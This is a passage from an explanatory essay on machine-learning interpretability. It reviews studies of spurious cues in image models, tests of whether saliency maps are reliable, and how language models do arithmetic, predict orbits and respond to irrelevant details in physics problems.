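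They tested this cue by filling the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and plain sky blue lowered it much less. On pictures without an aeroplane, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score. The effect was stronger in the roughly 3,800 wide pictures, which needed strips at the top and bottom, than in the roughly 900 upright ones, which needed them at the sides. Photographs of the sky usually leave out the ground, so plain strips at the top and bottom are common in pictures of aeroplanes.

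The padding was a minor cue, since most of the relevance in aeroplane pictures was still on the aeroplane. But no test on pictures from the same distribution could have revealed it, because the researchers had padded the test pictures in the same way. Someone looking at the original photographs would not have found it either, since the strips appeared only during processing.

### Models trained without labels

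Developers now often build image classifiers on top of a general model that learned from a large collection of pictures without labels for any particular task. A cue that the general model relies on can then affect every classifier built on it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) extended relevance propagation to such models. These models have no class score to explain, so the method explains why a model represents two pictures as similar. It shows which pairs of regions, one from each picture, produce the similarity.

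Similarity maps for PubMedCLIP, a general model for medical images, showed that it counted two chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19 as similar largely because both had writing on them. A COVID-19 classifier built on this model had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, which gives equal weight to patients with and without the disease. It was right about all 45 test images from the US National Institutes of Health, none of which showed COVID-19. But it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 patients (40%) from the other source who didn't have it. Unlike a comparison of hospitals, the similarity maps did not require knowing where each image came from.

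The researchers found similar behaviour in models trained on everyday pictures. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions, focused on logos on garbage trucks. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learned to recognise differently cropped versions of the same picture, focused on the people holding fish and ignored the fish. A person in the middle of a picture usually survives cropping, so the training method may have encouraged this.

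They also studied programs that look for defects in factory products. One, D2Neighbors, compares a photograph pixel by pixel with photographs of defect-free products. Heatmaps showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in irrelevant areas.

| Model and task | Change in the pictures | Before | After | After the change, with the model repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, types of truck | A logo on every picture | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
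| Barlow Twins, types of fish | Only pictures with people, classes balanced | 83.1% | 75.6% | not tried |
| D2Neighbors, product defects | A smoother way of shrinking the picture | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, product defects | A smoother way of shrinking the picture | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The defect scores are F1 scores, which combine missed defects and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1. Better image processing made D2Neighbors worse. Its share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26% because the smoothing removed the fine detail the model had relied on.

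Little of the drop in CLIP's accuracy came from the logo covering part of the truck, since an ordinary classifier trained with labels lost only 0.6 points on the same pictures. Kauffmann and colleagues then removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text and, for the defect programs, slightly blurred the pictures before processing them. Each change nearly eliminated the loss in performance, which is further evidence that the heatmaps had identified the right cause.

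### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the model

A heatmap can look convincing and still show nothing about what a model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the learned weights (the parameters that connect neurons) of an ImageNet-trained image classifier with random numbers, starting at the output and working down to the first layer. The network could then no longer recognise anything, so a heatmap that depends on what the network has learned should have changed completely.

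Plain gradient maps changed, and so did those from Grad-CAM, a method that shows which broad areas of a picture support a class. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture without a trained model.

Some other methods multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value, so the shape of a bird stays visible in the map even when the gradients are random. But the pattern of positive and negative values in these maps lost all correlation with the original maps almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A person who saw a bird in the map might think the explanation sensible, even though the network could no longer recognize birds.

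In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit.

They did not test relevance propagation, but they point out that in a simple kind of network, one version of it gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. The warning about visible outlines may therefore apply to it too.

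The replies dispute how much the test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the pictures and the task. The study used pictures of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one model to name the first and another to name the second. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each model had to name, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. It did as well as plain gradients on this test. In an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle, a map of the object's outline looks right whether or not it depends on the model.

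*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomizing a model's weights changed the heatmaps from every method it tried that left the gradients unmodified. So the failure was specific to certain methods rather than common to all heatmaps. But a heatmap can pass this test and still highlight the wrong place. The case against the horse classifier doesn't depend on whether heatmaps are reliable, because cutting out the tag changes the classifier's answer.

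### Cues that nobody suspects

A more serious objection for someone checking a large dataset is that heatmaps may help only people who already know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues (a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in pictures of dogs. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding the cue to pictures from other classes made the model choose the cue's class more than 85% of the time. They also trained models that did this less than 10% of the time.

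Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the picture and the researchers knew it was the cue. The heatmaps did poorly with the blur, which has no obvious location. On pictures without the tag, they gave little sign that anything was wrong with the model. They also often highlighted the tag for models that didn't use it.

The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some of the 200 about possible cues. The table gives the median answers.

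| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Model using the cue, no warning | Sound model, warning | Model using the cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the model's answers | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among people who had not been warned, those who saw an explanation rated the model that used the cue at 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only its answers. The explanations made people slightly more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Only people who had been warned and saw scores for named concepts tended to reject it. Those scores measure how much an answer depends on a concept the user supplies, so someone has to think of the tag first.

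These results are less damaging when the cue is common and visible. The horse tag appears on a fifth of the horse pictures, so a person looking at heatmaps of ten random horse pictures would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing at least one tag. Grouping also helps by putting all the tagged pictures together. But the person would still have to realise that the highlighted corner mattered, and a blurred background might not produce a distinct group.

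Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the explanations may contain the necessary information even when people can't see it. Using simple pictures of shapes, they trained 100 models that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not, and repeated this for each of three cues. They then trained a classifier to identify, from a single explanation, which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on 60 models left out of its training.

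When given heatmaps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 84% to 90% of the time even on pictures of the affected class that lacked the cue. When given the most influential training pictures instead of heatmaps, it was right 80% to 89% of the time overall.

This is good evidence that a cue leaves traces in explanations of pictures that don't contain it. But the method can't yet find an unknown cue, because the classifier was trained on examples from 140 models with known behavior, half of which relied on the cue it had to detect. A developer who had never thought of the cue could not have prepared those examples.

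### How language models add

Heatmaps show which parts of an input mattered, but not what a model did with them. If a heatmap highlights both numbers in "36 + 59", the model might be adding them or recalling the answer. To find out which, researchers look for the components that produce the answer and change them to see how the output changes.

The addition mentioned earlier, in which one route estimated the total and another found its last digit, comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two imprecise results can be enough to determine an exact answer. If the estimate places the total between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the total must be 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include only one that ends in 5.

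The researchers also found the last-digit component active in texts that contained no written sum. One was a citation whose publication year followed from the journal's age and volume number. A component that recurs wherever the same addition is needed is better evidence of a general ability than a stored answer to "36 + 59" would be.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe a similar process in less flattering terms. They traced arithmetic in several language models down to individual neurons. Many of the important neurons followed simple rules, such as responding when one of the numbers fell within a certain range or when the result had a certain last digit. Each neuron made a set of possible answers more probable, and the model reached the right answer when enough neurons raised its probability. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", as distinct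 from both memorising the sums and following a single algorithm.

Suppose a model has to add 47 and 36. One neuron makes every answer from 80 to 89 more likely, and another does the same for every answer ending in 3. Neither identifies the answer alone, but 83 is the only number that both make more likely. To check that the model used these rules, the researchers switched off the neurons whose rules applied to a given sum. Accuracy fell much more than when they switched off the same number of other neurons.

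### Orbits and physics problems

A model could predict the orbits of planets very well without having learned about gravity. Johannes Kepler described those orbits accurately in the early 17th century, decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a gravitational force that weakens with the square of the distance.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it a little further on a related task, predicting the force on a planet. Someone who had learned Newton's law from the orbits would need few examples to do this. The model did badly, and the formulas the researchers fitted to its answers were nonsensical and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. They concluded that the model had learned rules specific to its original task.

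The experiment shows that the model did not readily apply Newtonian mechanics to a new task. It is weaker evidence about what the model contained, because further training might not have used all of it. Researchers had drawn a similar conclusion about the Manhattan taxi model, but a later analysis of its internal states found an accurate street map. The failures also differ, since the taxi model made errors on the task it was built for, while the orbit model did well on its own task and poorly on a second one that its training had not required.

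The most recent of these studies examines how irrelevant details affect a correct answer. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote 155 sets of four physics problems. The problems in a set differ only in one detail, and a computer algebra program verified that this detail cannot change the answer. In one set, a 2 kg object moves at 6 m/s, so its kinetic energy is 36 joules whether the laboratory's floor area is 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres.

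Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, answered 36 joules every time. But its confidence in that answer varied with the size of the floor. The researchers measured this by the largest fall in the logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the right answer y:

S = max over j of [log p(y | first version) − log p(y | version j)]

A model that used only the mass and speed would have an S of 0. Here S was 1.03, which means the probability fell to about a third of its original value. S was at least 0.5 in half of the 140 sets for Qwen and in 23% for Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was greatest when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. When a problem whose answer was 6.928 also mentioned an unrelated torque of 6.9, the probability of the right answer fell by a factor of more than 20,000.

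Mishra and colleagues then looked for the cause inside Qwen. They chose 20 sets with large effects and switched off four attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another. They divided the reduction in S by the original S, so 1 would mean that the effect had disappeared. The average was 1.87, compared with 0.02 for random changes of the same size. The four heads therefore carry much of the irrelevant influence. But a value of 1.87 also means that switching them off typically reversed the effect. An S of 2 would become about −1.7, with the model now more confident when the detail changed.

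The researchers also trained a simple classifier to read Qwen's internal state before it answered and predict which sets would affect it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76. A classifier that used only the model's uncertainty about its next word scored 0.73, and the difference was not statistically clear. Reading the internal state therefore predicted these effects little better than a simpler signal from the model's output.

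### Whether a mechanism can show understanding

Researchers can sometimes learn from a model's mechanism what they can't learn from its score. In the earlier example, models A and B would give different answers only on items where the cue was misleading. If researchers looked inside B and found that its answer came entirely from the cue, they would know how it worked even without any such items. This is the strongest argument for looking inside a model when a dataset is too large to read.

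By Queloz and Beckmann's standard, a model must contain the right information, and that information must control its answer. If researchers can read a street map from a model's internal states, for example, the map controls the answer only if changing it changes the route. Many studies show only that the information is present, so experiments that switch off or alter a component provide stronger evidence.

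Some researchers take the bag of heuristics as a sign that language models don't understand arithmetic, because nothing in the model corresponds to the general rule for addition. A person who knows that rule can add numbers of any length, while rules about ranges and last digits work only for numbers within those ranges. The changing laws of force in the orbit experiment show the same weakness, since each law fitted some cases but no general law connected them.

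Millière and Rathkopf, by contrast, would judge even a strange procedure by how well it works on new cases. People adding in their heads also combine rough estimates with memorized facts, and few would say they don't understand addition.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Neurons that respond to the range of a number or the last digit of a sum are detecting features of the arithmetic itself, whereas the horse classifier's tag has nothing to do with horses, and adding more such cues would not change that. By the modest definition of understanding used earlier, a bag of arithmetical heuristics can therefore amount to understanding the sums it covers. That understanding extends only as far as the heuristics do, so a model whose rules fail at four digits understands less than one whose rules still work there.

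A model may also use a sound method and a shortcut at once. Qwen got the kinetic energy right, so some part of it evidently used the mass and speed, while the floor area affected its confidence through other components. It is more useful to ask how much each influence controls such a model's answer, and this may vary from problem to problem.

A mechanism is also evidence about only one task. Even if we knew exactly how a model adds two numbers, we would know little about how it diagnoses a patient or proves a theorem.

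An account of a mechanism becomes much more credible when it predicts mistakes nobody has seen yet. If researchers believe that a model's estimates cover totals only up to 1,000, they can predict that it will fail on larger sums and then test it on some. Lapuschkin and colleagues did the equivalent when they pasted the tag onto the car.
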